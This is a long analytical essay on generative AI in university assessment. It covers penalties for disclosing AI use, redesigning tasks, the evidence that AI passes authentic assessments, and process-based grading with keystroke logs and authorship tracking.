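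Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, ran a similar test at Microsoft in late 2025. Each of 447 software engineers reviewed four pieces of code, two with a note that AI had helped generate it and two with a note that it had not. The notes did not measurably change how the engineers rated the code or its author. The estimated effect on the author's perceived competence was −0.03 on a standardised scale, and the study was large enough to rule out a penalty of the size found in the earlier experiment, about −0.28. However, the same code received lower ratings when it came from a junior engineer.

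Almost 98% of these engineers themselves used AI to write code. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. Some engineers may have overlooked the one-sentence note about AI, but at least some noticed it, since their written comments mentioned AI in 28 of 238 reviews of code with the note and 7 of 236 reviews of code without it.

PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* reports a similar result from the experiments by Reif and colleagues. The penalty disappeared when the job involved a digital task that clearly suited AI, and frequent AI users were less likely to see other users as lazy.

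Familiarity does not always remove the penalty. Schilke and Reimann found it smaller, but still present, among people with favourable attitudes to technology. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* reports that 1,030 people who assessed advertisements for fictitious family doctors rated those who said they used AI as less warm and competent. The effect was stronger among younger participants, which suggests that the penalty is not simply a habit of older people.

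The amount of AI use disclosed also affects how work is judged, at least when the reviewer is an AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that AI systems reviewing research papers did not mark a paper down for disclosed AI assistance, but all of them did when the disclosure was that AI had done all the work.

Detailed disclosure can also reduce trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a small study of 40 news readers, found that trust in an article was about the same with a one-line note about AI as with no note. A detailed account lowered trust in lifestyle articles, but not in political ones. If this holds more widely, people have the most reason to avoid the most informative declarations.

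### The argument that disclosure is worthless

Ansari's article tests a claim that Sylvia Terbeck of Liverpool John Moores University made in a September 2026 post: that asking students whether and how much they used AI produces little of value and encourages "a culture of confession". Gonsalves comes close to this view. She told Kohli that universities have no real way to verify a declaration and that students have "no compelling incentive to be truthful". Times Higher Education observes that a student could meet the requirement by having AI write the whole assignment and acknowledging it, or by writing "I did not use AI" whether or not it was true.

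*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* adds an argument based on George Akerlof's 1970 economic analysis of the used-car market. Buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of good cars then withdraw, which lowers the average quality and so the price. Something similar can happen to voluntary disclosure. Readers who cannot check a declaration trust the declared work less, so some honest people stop declaring, which makes declaring seem more foolish to the rest.

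Defenders of disclosure make three replies, the first of which is that declarations teach people what acceptable use looks like. Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne told Kohli that declarations prompt students to reflect on their own practice and give lecturers some insight into it. HERDSA reports that the 214 students on the essay course built around declaring AI use responded well over two years, though this is the course designer's own account. Hwang and colleagues found that freelancers who had already worked under explicit AI policies were better at interpreting new ones, which suggests that people learn from clear rules. But if most of the class leaves the form blank, students could learn that nobody takes the rules on AI seriously.

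The second reply is that a declaration makes a later lie provable. A student who leaves a form blank can say she forgot, but one who signs "I used no AI" has made a false statement if she used it. King's College London's *King's guidance on generative AI for teaching, assessment and feedback* warns that misrepresenting AI use may also fall under the university's policy on non-academic misconduct. The student in the ombudsman's case had not declared AI use but then told examiners about it, so the university could compare the two accounts.

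But a signature does not help the university discover the AI use. It raises the penalty if other evidence turns up, such as an admission or an invented reference. It may also deter people who would leave a box blank but would hesitate to sign a false statement.

The third reply is that disclosure works where people lose nothing by being honest. The Microsoft engineers were very comfortable with managers and colleagues knowing about their AI use, and the freelancers were more willing to disclose when clients encouraged AI. Student Voice AI's *Consistent GenAI governance is associated with student trust and disclosure* summarises a study by Xia and Wei in which students were more open about AI where they found the rules consistent. This association may not be causal, since students who trust their university may also judge its rules more kindly.

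*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* offers preregistration, the practice of publishing a study's plan before collecting the data, as a model for AI declarations. Scientists at first resisted preregistration because it seemed to admit that they were untrustworthy. Within about a decade it became a mark of quality, largely because leading journals required and displayed it. The comparison is imperfect because anyone can check a published study against its registered plan, but nobody can check an AI declaration against what the author did.

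Terbeck's claim holds for a general statement about AI use on a marked essay, which is uninformative and puts the student at risk, but it is too strong for a specific question whose answer cannot hurt the person answering.

### When a disclosure is worth having

People need to know what to declare. The researchers interviewed for *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) saw disclosure as an honour system and asked for "a clear threshold". Some said they would mention only substantial use. Hwang and colleagues propose a "disclosure ladder" that requires more as the AI contributes more. Under it, minor help such as proofreading needs no statement, supporting help needs a brief note, and a substantial contribution needs a summary of the process. Work done entirely by AI needs approval in advance or an audit. Gonsalves would rather have teachers say at the outset how much AI each task allows.

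Everyone should have to answer, including people who used no AI. That way, nobody can mistake a blank form for a denial of AI use, and the office can send it back to the student as unfinished.

Disclosing AI use should not lower a student's mark. This is easy to ensure on an open task, where AI use breaks no rule and the mark describes the work itself. It is impossible on a task meant to show unaided ability, so the university needs better evidence there than the student's word. Paterson argues that disclosure should not be the only basis for penalising students, since dishonest students would then have an advantage over honest ones. A department can keep declarations from markers until they have finished grading.

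*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* recommends that journals and conferences check whether changing the disclosure statement changes their decisions. A department could test its markers the same way, by giving two groups identical essays with different declarations. If the marks differ, students have good reason not to disclose their AI use.

Finally, somebody has to use the answers. A lecturer who learns that most of her class asked a chatbot to explain the alliance system can spend part of the next lecture on it, which also shows students that their honesty had an effect. At work the benefit is more immediate. If an analyst tells her manager that a chatbot compiled the table of competitors' prices and that she checked only the first ten rows, the manager knows which rows to check before the report goes to a client.

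## Redesigned tasks

Besides setting rules and asking for declarations, a lecturer can change the task, which most writers on AI and assessment recommend and call "redesign". The term covers two aims. One is to set work that AI does badly, so that students gain little by using it. The other is to set work in which the lecturer expects everyone to use AI, and to grade the judgement each student adds.

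The history lecturer could ask how the First World War began as seen from one particular town, using letters in its archive. She could also hand out a chatbot's essay on the war's causes and ask students what is wrong with it. The archive task gives a reliable mark only while chatbots do it badly. The critique still works when students have access to an excellent chatbot, provided the criticism is their own. A department that confuses the two kinds of task will not notice when chatbots have become good enough to do the first.

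### What Ansari found

Ansari tested the case for redesign directly. He took Terbeck's September 2026 post, which attacks much more than disclosure, and drew four claims from it:

- Where AI can do the intended work, redesigning the task is more sustainable than detecting or banning AI.
- Asking students whether and how much they used AI produces little useful information.
- Universities should test unaided ability directly, in controlled conditions.
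- Journals should judge a peer review by its quality, however much of it a human typed.

He compared these claims with 41 research and sector sources and with his 55 policy documents. Of the policy documents, 36 support the claims overall, 14 are mixed and two challenge them. Of the research sources, 22 support the claims and eight are mixed. Most of the others, including six works on research methods, are not relevant to them.

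These totals are weaker evidence than they look. Each document has one code for its overall direction, so the totals don't show which of the four claims it supports. Ansari did the coding with a language model's help, no second person has repeated it, and nine of the 55 documents come from King's College London. Ansari's narrower counts are more useful. Of the 23 documents that take a position on detection, 16 reject detectors, five treat detector scores only as an indicator, and one, from United Arab Emirates University, requires staff to use detectors. Only two documents focus on catching and punishing AI use, but only seven make redesign their main response, and 21 mention checking a student's process or questioning the student aloud.

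Research on redesign consists largely of proposals. Of the 27 sources on assessment design, 15 are theoretical and five report empirical studies. Ansari therefore supports redesign only when a university combines it with assurance, and he says his own method for designing tasks is untested.

### Nine questions in order

The method is a chain of questions that a lecturer answers before setting a task:

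1. What is the intended learning outcome?
2. Can AI already do the work, and how long is that answer likely to hold?
3. Must the student show this ability without AI?
4. Is using AI part of the ability that the university certifies?
5. What evidence of the student's own thinking does the university need?
6. Which format provides that evidence?
7. Should the task forbid, limit, permit or require AI?
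8. How will the university check learning: by marking the finished work, following the process, asking questions aloud, watching students, supervising a test, or several of these?
9. What does this choice do to the validity, reliability and fairness of the result, and to accessibility, workload, privacy and relevance to professional life?

Many university policies begin with the seventh question. Florian Klapproth, a researcher whom Ansari credits, had already argued that the rule on AI should follow from the learning outcome. Ansari adds the questions about what AI can do, whether using AI is itself a skill to certify, how to check learning and what the check costs.

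The intended outcome of the history essay might be that students can weigh rival explanations of the war. AI can already write such an essay, and lecturers should expect that to remain true. A history degree presumably certifies that its holders can weigh explanations themselves, so the lecturer needs to find out why a student prefers one explanation to another. A few unpredictable questions in person can show this, whereas an essay written at home cannot. The lecturer sets the rule on AI last, and can permit AI in the essay because the evidence about the student comes from the questions. This approach takes staff time and disadvantages students who express themselves badly aloud.

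For the second question, Ansari borrows a theory that language models are strong at finding patterns, increasingly good at deduction and weakest at proposing new explanations. He warns against relying on it because what AI can do keeps changing, the theory concerns scientific discovery, and AI already matches students on many of the harder tasks in ordinary coursework.

### Friction and assurance

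The chain leads to two kinds of change, friction and assurance, and Ansari's most useful contribution is distinguishing them. Lecturers can add friction by asking for data that students collected themselves, using very recent or in-class material, having students pose the problem as well as solve it, or asking them to reflect on their own mistakes. Assurance comes from supervised work, unpredictable oral questions tied to the learning outcomes, and results from several such assessments across a degree.

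Friction becomes less effective as models improve. Assurance depends much less on what models can do, though Ansari expects people to find ways around it as it becomes standard. Staged drafts fall between the two, since a student can fabricate the drafts after writing the essay.

His worked example is a 500-word essay on psychologist Albert Bandura's social learning theory, which holds that people learn partly by observing and imitating others. He redesigns the task four times.

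| Version | Task | What a good answer shows about the student |
|---|---|---|
| A | Describe the theory in 500 words | Very little, because a chatbot produces exactly this |
| B | Decide, from two named studies, whether Bandura's theory or a rival one gives the better account of a case that the lecturer supplies | Ability to choose and weigh evidence, if the student did the weighing |
| C | Submit a research question, search strategy, annotated sources, plan, draft, final text and reflection | How the inquiry developed, if the record is genuine |
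| D | Find the errors in an AI-written account, check it against sources, improve it and justify the changes | Ability to evaluate AI output, if the criticism is the student's own |
| E | Write on the topic with any tools, then defend particular choices aloud | Quality of the text, and the student's own understanding of it |

Version B only adds friction, although it looks much more demanding than version A and may make a marker feel safer. The supplied case is new, so a model cannot have seen it in training, but a student can paste it into the chatbot with the question. In version D, students are graded on their judgement about AI, but a student working at home can ask AI for the critique too. Only version E provides full assurance, because a chatbot cannot sit an oral examination in the student's place. For the same reason, Ansari recommends pairing C and D with a short oral or supervised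 check.

He does not rank the five from worst to best. A course meant only to give students practice in reading about Bandura could keep version A and not count it towards the degree.

### Do authentic tasks keep AI out?

For years, the standard advice for preventing cheating was to set "authentic" assignments, which resemble the problems people meet at work. If AI did badly on such tasks, lecturers would have a fairly easy solution. Two British studies tested whether it does.

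NCFE, an awarding body for vocational qualifications, reports the larger study in *Our Assessment Innovation Fund pilot with The Open University*. Between March and July 2024, 43 markers graded 944 scripts written by students or AI in answer to 59 questions of 17 types. They also flagged scripts they thought were AI-generated. The AI answers passed on 58 of the 59 questions. The exception asked for an activity plan that applied specific course material, and its marking guidance was unambiguous.

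AI did best at level 3, the standard of English A-levels, and its marks fell at each of the three higher levels, which correspond to the years of a bachelor's degree. Its performance did not vary by subject. The questions most resistant to AI asked students to write for a particular audience, report an observation or reflect on their own work practice, but AI answers could still pass all three types. For example, a chatbot can invent a plausible account of work practice.

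Mellor's *AI can pass almost all level 3 assessments, study finds* describes a study in which markers received training, halfway through, in how to recognise AI text. They then caught more AI scripts at every level except level 3, but also flagged more genuine student work. The supposed hallmarks of AI writing, such as superficial answers that drift from the question, are also common in weaker students' work. In the article, Jonquil Lowe of the Open University concludes that institutions should write more "robust questions" that require students to explicitly apply what they have learnt. The study's results suggest that such questions lower AI's marks, but not below a pass.

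The smaller study, *The impact of generative AI on academic integrity of authentic assessments* (Kofinas, Tsay and Pike, 2025), tested whether authenticity helps markers spot AI. The researchers rated the authenticity of six assignments from two British business schools. For each assignment they prepared seven scripts: three by past students, the same three partly rewritten by ChatGPT 3.5, and one they produced entirely with ChatGPT in no more than 90 minutes. Four pairs of experienced lecturers each marked the 21 scripts from one school and then guessed which ones involved AI.

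The pairs classified 86%, 43%, 33% and 33% of the scripts correctly. An answer of "unsure" counted as wrong, so one pair scored 33% even though it classified all seven first-year scripts correctly and was unsure about the other 14. The most successful pair included the leader of two of the modules, who had taught groups of about 20 students and knew how they wrote. These markers also relied on signs such as flawless grammar and American spelling, which Kofinas and colleagues expect to disappear.

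Authenticity made very little difference to how accurately markers classified the scripts. They did best on one of the two most authentic assignments, where both pairs classified every script correctly, and worst on the other, where the pairs got almost none right. With only eight markers, the study could have missed a modest benefit, and none of the assignments took place in a real workplace. But the results don't support the hope that a realistic written case study will expose AI use. The scripts that ChatGPT wrote alone earned between 55 and 70, comfortably above a pass.

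Three of the four pairs of markers also gave marks of 52 to 62 to student work that had originally earned 70 or more. Kofinas and colleagues suspect that the markers, who knew that some scripts came from AI, had grown wary of polished writing.

### What newer models change

Both experiments used models that were weak by the standards of 2026, so their results probably underestimate what AI can now do on the same tasks. Only one of the 27 design sources in Ansari's review treats the work it targets as something AI does less well. Browser agents such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas can complete steps on web pages for a student, so splitting an assignment into many small online activities adds little protection.

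The Open University's learning designers now say that no assessment is AI-proof. The university's *Generative AI and Assessment toolkit v2* (2026) advises staff to assume that students have powerful AI tools, and to design tasks around reasoning and judgement. But it also recommends that students show thinking that AI cannot easily produce. This still relies on making AI harder to use, so staff who follow the advice will have to keep checking what AI can do.

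*Assessment Design in the GenAI Era* (Islam and Roelleke, 2026) describes how the teaching team of a database course at Queen Mary University of London tested each draft exam question on tools students were likely to use, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. If a simple prompt produced a nearly complete answer, the team added a scenario, their own database layout, course terminology or a small detail that a careless reader would miss, then tested the question again. In one case they changed "list and explain" to "list and classify".

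The tools outlined queries well in SQL, the standard language for retrieving information from databases, but they sometimes counted the wrong thing. They were weaker at deciding how to divide a situation into the separate objects a database should record. So there was still friction in the 2025–26 academic year, at least against the generic prompts students tend to try first. A student who also uploaded the lecture notes would supply much of the missing context. Islam and Roelleke say the testing takes a lot of time and staff must repeat it as the tools change.

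### The case for contextual tasks

The best argument for friction comes from Gonsalves, the King's lecturer who studied disclosure forms. In *Contextual assessment design in the age of generative AI* (2025), an opinion piece, she argues that realism alone is not enough and that lecturers should build five kinds of context into a task: practical, situational, experiential, interdisciplinary and ethical. A marketing student might plan a campaign for a particular shop, within its owner's budget, drawing on her own visits and responding to a customer's ethical objection. Ansari summarises the reasoning as a claim that AI struggles with complexity and personal interpretation. He replies that the evidence for this dates from 2023 and that current tools complete many such tasks. Gonsalves acknowledges that the framework has not yet been validated empirically.

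The two disagree mainly about how long the advantage lasts, but even a temporary advantage can be worth having. If a student would gain 5 marks by using AI, a 50-mark penalty deters them only if the chance of proof is at least 10%. If a contextual task cuts the gain to 2 marks, a 4% chance is enough. When a new model restores the gain to 5 marks, the required chance rises back to 10%, and the lecturer may not notice because the essays just get better.

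Context is also valuable for reasons unrelated to AI. A student who visits the shop may learn something that no textbook contains, and lecturers revise their assignments from time to time anyway.

Redesigned tasks still have two drawbacks. Students can type much of the context into a chatbot. In the archive task, a student could photograph twenty letters, upload them and ask for an essay, or have the chatbot invent a few letters if nobody checks. Friction can also hurt honest students, because a question too hard for a strong model will probably be too hard for many of them. A lecturer who keeps raising the difficulty to stay ahead of AI makes the task hardest for students who work without it.

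### Grading what students do with AI

The Queen Mary course went on to make AI or web use compulsory in part of its online exam. Earlier online exams without invigilators had brought growing collusion and other misconduct. In the new questions, which Islam and Roelleke call X1-X2-X3, each answer has three parts:

- **X1** is an extract of up to 100 words from an answer that the student obtained from AI or the web, with the source, the time and a screenshot of the whole screen.
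- **X2** is the student's own answer and an account of how it differs from X1. A student who would change nothing must explain why X1 is right.
- **X3** says what the student learned and rates the sourced answer, for example out of five stars, with a reason.

The first and last parts require little more than a paragraph, and X2 has a limit of 200 words. Each part carries 6 of the 18 points. Students earn the X1 points for a relevant, well-documented extract, whatever the quality of the AI answer. A student who completes only X1 can earn a third of the marks, below the 40% that British universities usually require for a pass.

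In one worked example, the AI answer treats a data source, its owner and its provider as a single object in the database. A good student separates them, explains that the answer mixes up objects and their attributes, and rates it low or middling because it is useful only as a starting point. The marker can see the student's correction as well as a finished design whose origin is uncertain.

The results were mixed. Twenty-five students handed in a practice exam, attempting 50 questions between them, and only 22 of the 50 answers had real content in all three parts. In those 22, twenty criticised or corrected the sourced answer, and five judged it broadly sufficient (some did both). Assessed coursework with the same structure gave these marks for 251 students:

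| Task | Average out of 18 | Students with 15 or more |
|---|---|---|
| SQL queries | 11.5 | 28% |
| Database design | 6.6 | 10% |

On the two hardest design items, 53% and 70% of students scored zero, so compulsory AI did not give everyone a high mark. The study had no comparison group, and Islam and Roelleke do not claim that students learned more or that the marks are more valid than those from earlier exams. Staff spent less effort on policing and more on writing questions, checking evidence and interpreting answers. The screenshots also raise a privacy problem, because they show the whole screen and can capture more than the exam.

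A harder problem is that a student can paste the X1 answer into a second chatbot and ask for a corrected version, a list of differences and a star rating with reasons. In an unsupervised exam, X2 and X3 may then be as much AI's work as X1. The low marks suggest that few students did this successfully, but a better model or prompt could change that. Ansari's objection to the AI-written account of Bandura applies here too, so the task needs a short in-person check before a mark can count as evidence of the student's judgement.

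The design also needs AI to make mistakes. Students can show their judgement by correcting the sourced answer, so the lecturers chose questions that the tools answered inadequately. If a model answers perfectly, students can only explain why the answer is good, which is easier and gives a marker less evidence of their judgement. Tasks that expect AI use therefore also depend on AI's shortcomings, unless the lecturer grades something other than error-finding, such as the choice of a question or the defence of a decision.

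### Who has the better tool

When a task expects students to use AI, unequal access to good tools and unequal experience with them can affect results. Ansari notes that, in the British student surveys, students from lower social grades report using some AI tools less. A blanket ban on AI can also create unequal access by taking away software that disabled students rely on.

Queen Mary designed the exam around free tools and gave no credit for the quality of the AI answer. Students therefore don't need to buy a subscription, but those with a paid model can still use it to improve X2. Uppsala University in Sweden requires that students get approved tools for free whenever a course expects them to use AI. This is fairer, and the lecturer knows which tool to test questions on, but the university has to pay. Under either policy, some students will have more experience with AI than others, so a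 course that grades AI use should teach it first, as Queen Mary did with practice rounds before the exam.

### Better work and less learning

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of a GPT-4 tutor in a Turkish school trial, which remains the strongest evidence that students can do better work with AI and learn less from it. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran in autumn 2023 in about fifty classrooms across three year groups, with four 90-minute sessions.

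| Group | Practice results, compared with no AI | Unaided exam, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutor with safeguards | 127% better | Harm largely removed |

In the trial, students with the ordinary chatbot used it as a "crutch" during practice. Students whose chatbot had safeguards improved most in practice, but the trial found only that the safeguards prevented harm, not that they produced extra learning. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where Hamsa Bastani works, reports that students who used AI, even high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned, so lecturers cannot rely on students to notice the problem.

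André Barcaui's randomised trial, which Ansari summarises, examined university-level study over a longer period. Its 120 participants studied either with ChatGPT or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group answered 57.5% of questions correctly and the other group 68.5%, a gap of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for an educational experiment. However, only 85 people took the test, and if the dropouts differed between the groups, the true gap could be smaller or larger.

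More recent work has reached similar conclusions. FutureEd's *From the Field* discusses a June 2026 working paper on mathematics, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the mental effort that produces learning. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review by a company that sells AI tools, reports that general-purpose chatbots without teaching support can harm critical thinking.

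These findings may stay valid longer than findings about what AI can do, because a model that answers better gives students no new reason to do the thinking themselves. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many studies, found no significant difference in learning effects between ChatGPT 3.5 and the more capable ChatGPT 4, though this is weak evidence that no difference exists.

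The trials show that access to AI alone is a poor design, but not that courses should avoid AI. *GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education*, a quasi-experiment with trainee chemistry teachers, found that the group that prepared with AI produced worse lesson plans than the group that prepared by reading. It recommends requiring students to check their work against standards, verify evidence and revise, and counting these steps towards the grade. X1-X2-X3 attempts something similar, although nobody has yet tested whether its students remember more a few weeks later.

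Students also need to know a subject before they can be graded on how well they judge AI's work in it. The database student who separated the owner from the data source had to understand database design to see the chatbot's mistake. A course that expects AI use from the first week may leave students unable to do later tasks that ask them to criticise it, so the history lecturer has reason to ask her students to build their own argument before she gives them a chatbot's.

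Employers rarely need to design tasks that AI does badly. But a junior analyst who has a chatbot draft every report may, like the Turkish pupils, produce excellent work while gaining little of the skill needed to check it. The trial involved schoolchildren learning mathematics, so it only suggests that analysts face the same risk. A manager can reduce the risk by having the analyst work out some estimates before consulting the chatbot and then explain any differences.

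## Grading the process

The teachers in the Turkish trial might have noticed sooner that pupils with good practice answers were learning poorly if they had looked at how the pupils reached those answers. Process-based assessment gives students feedback or marks for how they develop a piece of work, either as well as or instead of assessing the finished product. Durham University's *Assessment as a learning process* (2025) contrasts this with assessing only the final essay, report or presentation.

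### Forms of process evidence

The history lecturer could spread her essay over five weeks and collect several kinds of evidence along the way.

| Form | What the student hands in | What the lecturer can learn if it is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Staged submission | A question, outline, draft and final essay on separate dates | How the argument developed |
| Annotated sources | A note on what each source argues and why she used it | How she read and chose her sources |
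| Design log | Dated notes on decisions and abandoned ideas | Why the essay took its final form |
| Version history | The file's saved changes, sometimes with a replay of the typing | When text appeared, and whether it arrived in large blocks |
| Reflection | A page on what was difficult and what she changed | How she judges her own work |
| Portfolio | Selected pieces from the whole term, with a commentary | Her progress across several tasks |
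| AI conversation with corrections | Her questions, the chatbot's replies and what she rejected | What the AI contributed and how critically she treated it |

Courses often combine these forms. *Writing With Machines and Peers* (2025) describes a writing course in which students submitted a first draft to an AI reviewer in week 4. The reviewer assessed the draft against a rubric and answered follow-up questions. Students then revised it, and in week 5 each student reviewed two classmates' work. Students also wrote a reflection after each review, explaining what they had done with the suggestions.

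Akbar and colleagues report on a July 2026 workshop of computing educators, where the most concrete proposal was to have students submit their finished code, their conversations with AI, and a video reflection. Students would have to point out their own contribution, so a raw transcript would not be enough.

### Three premises

The argument for treating this material as better evidence than the finished essay has three premises:

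1. Learning happens while a student does the work.
2. Doing the work leaves traces, such as drafts, notes and edits.
3. Those traces are harder to fake than the finished product.

The premise about learning has the most support. Besides the Turkish trial, there is earlier research on a "doer effect", in which people learn more from active practice than from watching or reading (cited in Tran, Brown and Price, 2026, *I never knew what Provena did*).

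The traces of how a student worked are incomplete. Tim Fawns of Monash University points out in HERDSA's *Process over product* that drafts and reflections are themselves products, "sanitised packages of evidence" that students prepare to suit what they think the assessor expects. Even an honest student tidies her account in hindsight, and may leave out the week she lost on a dead end, although recovering from it could have taught her more than anything else.

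The premise that the writing process is hard to fake looked reasonable in 2023. In Education Week's *AI Can Mimic Students’ Writing Styles* (2023), a teacher who collected brainstorming notes, outlines and first drafts said that using AI for the entire process sounded like a lot of work. The Learning Agency, an American education organisation, went further, arguing that logging keystrokes would stay reliable as models improved because it captures the writing process, "something AI cannot replicate".

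### A process that never happened

AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on a computer with little supervision, have removed most of the work of faking a writing process. An agent can produce a finished essay, then a rougher draft, notes on the sources and a reflection on invented difficulties. Separate deadlines do not prevent this, because the student can ask for each stage when it is due.

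Educators at the workshop had already met simpler versions of the problem. One had asked for transcripts of students' evaluations of AI output, and the students had AI produce the evaluations too. Another had tried video, which is harder to generate than text, and found students using AI to write the scripts. Participants in a discussion of grading asked whether instructors who assess process are measuring learning or just access to a polished tool and skill in prompting it. If students can fabricate better evidence of their process with a better tool, the grade partly depends on which tool they can afford.

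Nobody at the workshop could name a kind of process evidence that AI cannot generate. Instructors in the discussion on fairness collected process evidence, but all of them said they did not grade it. This shows that some people who value the evidence are unwilling to base grades on it. The workshop can't show how often students fabricate a process, because it was a two-hour conversation among educators who had chosen to attend.

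Version histories and keystroke logs are harder to fake than drafts and reflections, because software records them as the student types. A student typing 40 words a minute could copy out a chatbot's 1,500-word essay in under 40 minutes, but people type differently when they copy than when they compose. The Learning Agency cites research by Crossley and colleagues in which people composing their own text paused more before words and sentences, and deleted and revised more, than people transcribing. Tran and colleagues summarise similar work on a programming course, where most of the students whose submissions looked highly suspicious had typed their code, but had spent little time on it and written it almost straight through.

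Bucknell University reports that models identified AI-assisted writing from typing patterns with very high accuracy in controlled tests, while methods that examined only the finished text often did little better than guessing. Forged typing patterns fooled some of the models at first. Keystroke logging therefore makes cheating harder, but only as long as typing patterns are troublesome to forge.

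Even a writing log that nobody could forge would miss help with ideas and structure, just as a detector does. A student who takes her argument from a chatbot on her phone and then writes the essay herself will leave the same kinds of pauses, deletions and revisions as a student who had no help.

### Evidence for teaching

Process evidence can help students learn and prove who did the work, but the same drafts may not serve both purposes well. It helps with teaching because a lecturer who reads an outline in week 2 can warn a student that her question is too broad while there is still time to change it. Durham University says that spreading the work out also keeps students on track and avoids a pile-up of deadlines, though it gives no measurements of these benefits. Spreading the work out should also make students less tempted to hand a whole night's work to a chatbot.

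In *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote* (Zafar, Minhas and colleagues, 2025), 20 students wrote timed essays in a tool that logged their typing. A language model then gave them feedback based on the final essay alone and feedback that also used the log, and they preferred the feedback that used the log. In *Student perceptions of screen recording and screencast assignments in first-year writing*, a survey of 76 students suggested that recording their own screens was easy and focused their attention on the writing process. Both studies are small and rely on students' opinions, which are weaker evidence than a measured gain in learning.

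Fabrication does limited damage when an assignment is used only for teaching. If an outline carries no marks, a student who submits a chatbot's version loses the practice and gains only feedback on the chatbot's work.

Trying to prove authorship can undermine teaching, because good feedback depends on students showing work that is unfinished or wrong. A student who thinks a misconduct panel may read her notes has a reason to write them for the panel. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 14% of students said recording made them less willing to experiment or make mistakes. One student reported feeling "like I needed to be right the first time".

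### Replaying the writing

Authorship-tracking tools record how a document was written, and their makers offer them to honest students as a defence. Mills's *Writing process tracking is coming to Grammarly* describes Grammarly's tool, Authorship. It produces a report with the time spent on the document, a sped-up replay of the writing, and labels meant to show whether each passage is human-authored, AI-generated, sourced or unverified.

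Students have reason to want such a defence. In a survey that Times Higher Education's *AI ‘double-edged sword’ increases anxiety among students* reports, 52% of Australian respondents put being wrongly accused of cheating among their top three fears about AI. (A company that sells student support commissioned it.) Leigh Burrell, a student at the University of Houston-Downtown, received a zero on an assignment worth 15% of her course grade because her professor believed a chatbot had written it. As Holtermann (2025), in *A new headache for honest students*, reports, her Google Docs history showed two days of drafting and revision. She eventually got the grade restored, according to NextDraft's *I Know You Are But What Am AI?*

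Replays can also show differences that are not visible in a finished essay. *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of students writing essays with ChatGPT, includes one student who copied most of the question into the chatbot and received a complete essay. Another developed the ideas and structure but put new content from ChatGPT directly into the final text. The researchers could tell these cases apart because their platform recorded the ChatGPT conversations as well as the typing. An ordinary version history does not include what a student did on another device.

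In *How to Save the Take-Home Essay by Making the Writing Process Visible*, Gortmaker (2026) argues for replays as a teacher. He has kept take-home essays in small seminars and a 70-student lecture by using Process Feedback, a free browser extension that analyses drafting patterns in Google Docs. He regards a detector score as a black box, whereas he and the student can discuss a replay. That is an advantage, but it depends on the teacher treating odd patterns as a reason to talk with the student.

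Edit history is a weaker defence than students may hope. In The Morningside Post's *No Artificial Ingredients* (2025), a student accused of using AI realised that it "can only prove originality to an extent", since a cheat could paste in AI text line by line. The student had never logged into ChatGPT, so there was no usage record to show either.

Tracking can also cast suspicion on honest students. Tran and colleagues describe a tool whose self-check flagged nearly every file because the assignments began with starter code that students had to paste in. A student who drafts on paper and types up the result, or dictates into her phone, will leave a record that looks like copying.

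A survey covered 73 of the 158 students on a course that required Provena, a program that logs keystrokes and edits. Ten per cent of each homework grade depended on whether Provena had collected logs. Seventy per cent of respondents said they would happily keep using it if it had no bugs, and 67% agreed that it made grading fairer. One student liked knowing that "if I ever got accused of cheating I could prove I didn't". Half feared that it would mistake their normal habits for cheating, and 60% still believed that classmates used unauthorised help at least somewhat often.

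These conditions were mild, since the instructors did not use Provena to accuse anyone that term. One of the researchers also designed the tool. Compulsory logging of this kind is surveillance, whatever its legal status, so an institution that has ruled out surveillance can use only records that students keep and choose to share.

### How a voluntary record becomes compulsory

Voluntary sharing may not stay voluntary. Peppet (2011) explains why in *Unraveling Privacy*, using an economist's example of sellers whose crates hold up to 100 oranges. Buyers can't open a crate before paying, but sellers face stiff penalties for lying. The seller with 100 oranges announces the number because buyers would otherwise assume there are fewer. The seller with 99 then has the same reason to disclose, and so on down to the seller with one. No rule requires sellers to disclose, but they all have reason to,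 because buyers take silence as a sign that a crate holds few oranges.

Writing records can follow the same course. Suppose AI wrote 300 of 1,000 essays and students can choose to attach a record of their writing. At first, only honest students attach one.

| Honest students who attach a record | Students without a record | Share of those without a record who used AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 30% |
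| 50% | 650 | 46% |
| 80% | 440 | 68% |
| 95% | 335 | 90% |

In the last row, 35 honest students have no record, for example because they wrote on paper or value their privacy. Their behaviour hasn't changed, but a lecturer who knows the figures would now think each of them 90% likely to have used AI.

AI users then have a strong reason to fabricate records. If half of them succeed, 150 of the 815 students with records (18%) have forged them. Of the 185 students without records, 81% used AI, which is enough to meet a "more likely than not" standard of proof. A panel that acted on missing records alone would punish 35 innocent students and clear the 150 who forged theirs.

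In the MLA-CCCC Joint Task Force on Writing and AI's *What is process tracking and how is it used* (2024), Leonardo Flores warned that institutions could easily turn an opt-in tool into a requirement. This has already happened in part. Grammarly says that Authorship tracks nothing without a student's consent and that students control who sees the report. But according to a St. John's University help page, submissions for assignments that use Authorship should include the report.

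Missing records also count against people where no tool is compulsory. Australian Catholic University's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* lists "very short editing times (with no drafts)" among the signs of AI use. Bergin (2025) reports in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* that the university's integrity officers asked accused students for their notes and internet search histories, which the university says it no longer does.

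The same pressure exists outside education. *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (Illingworth, 2026) recounts how the novelist Jerry Falade's agents withdrew his book from a deal reportedly worth over two million dollars because they could no longer establish how it was written. Falade denies using AI.

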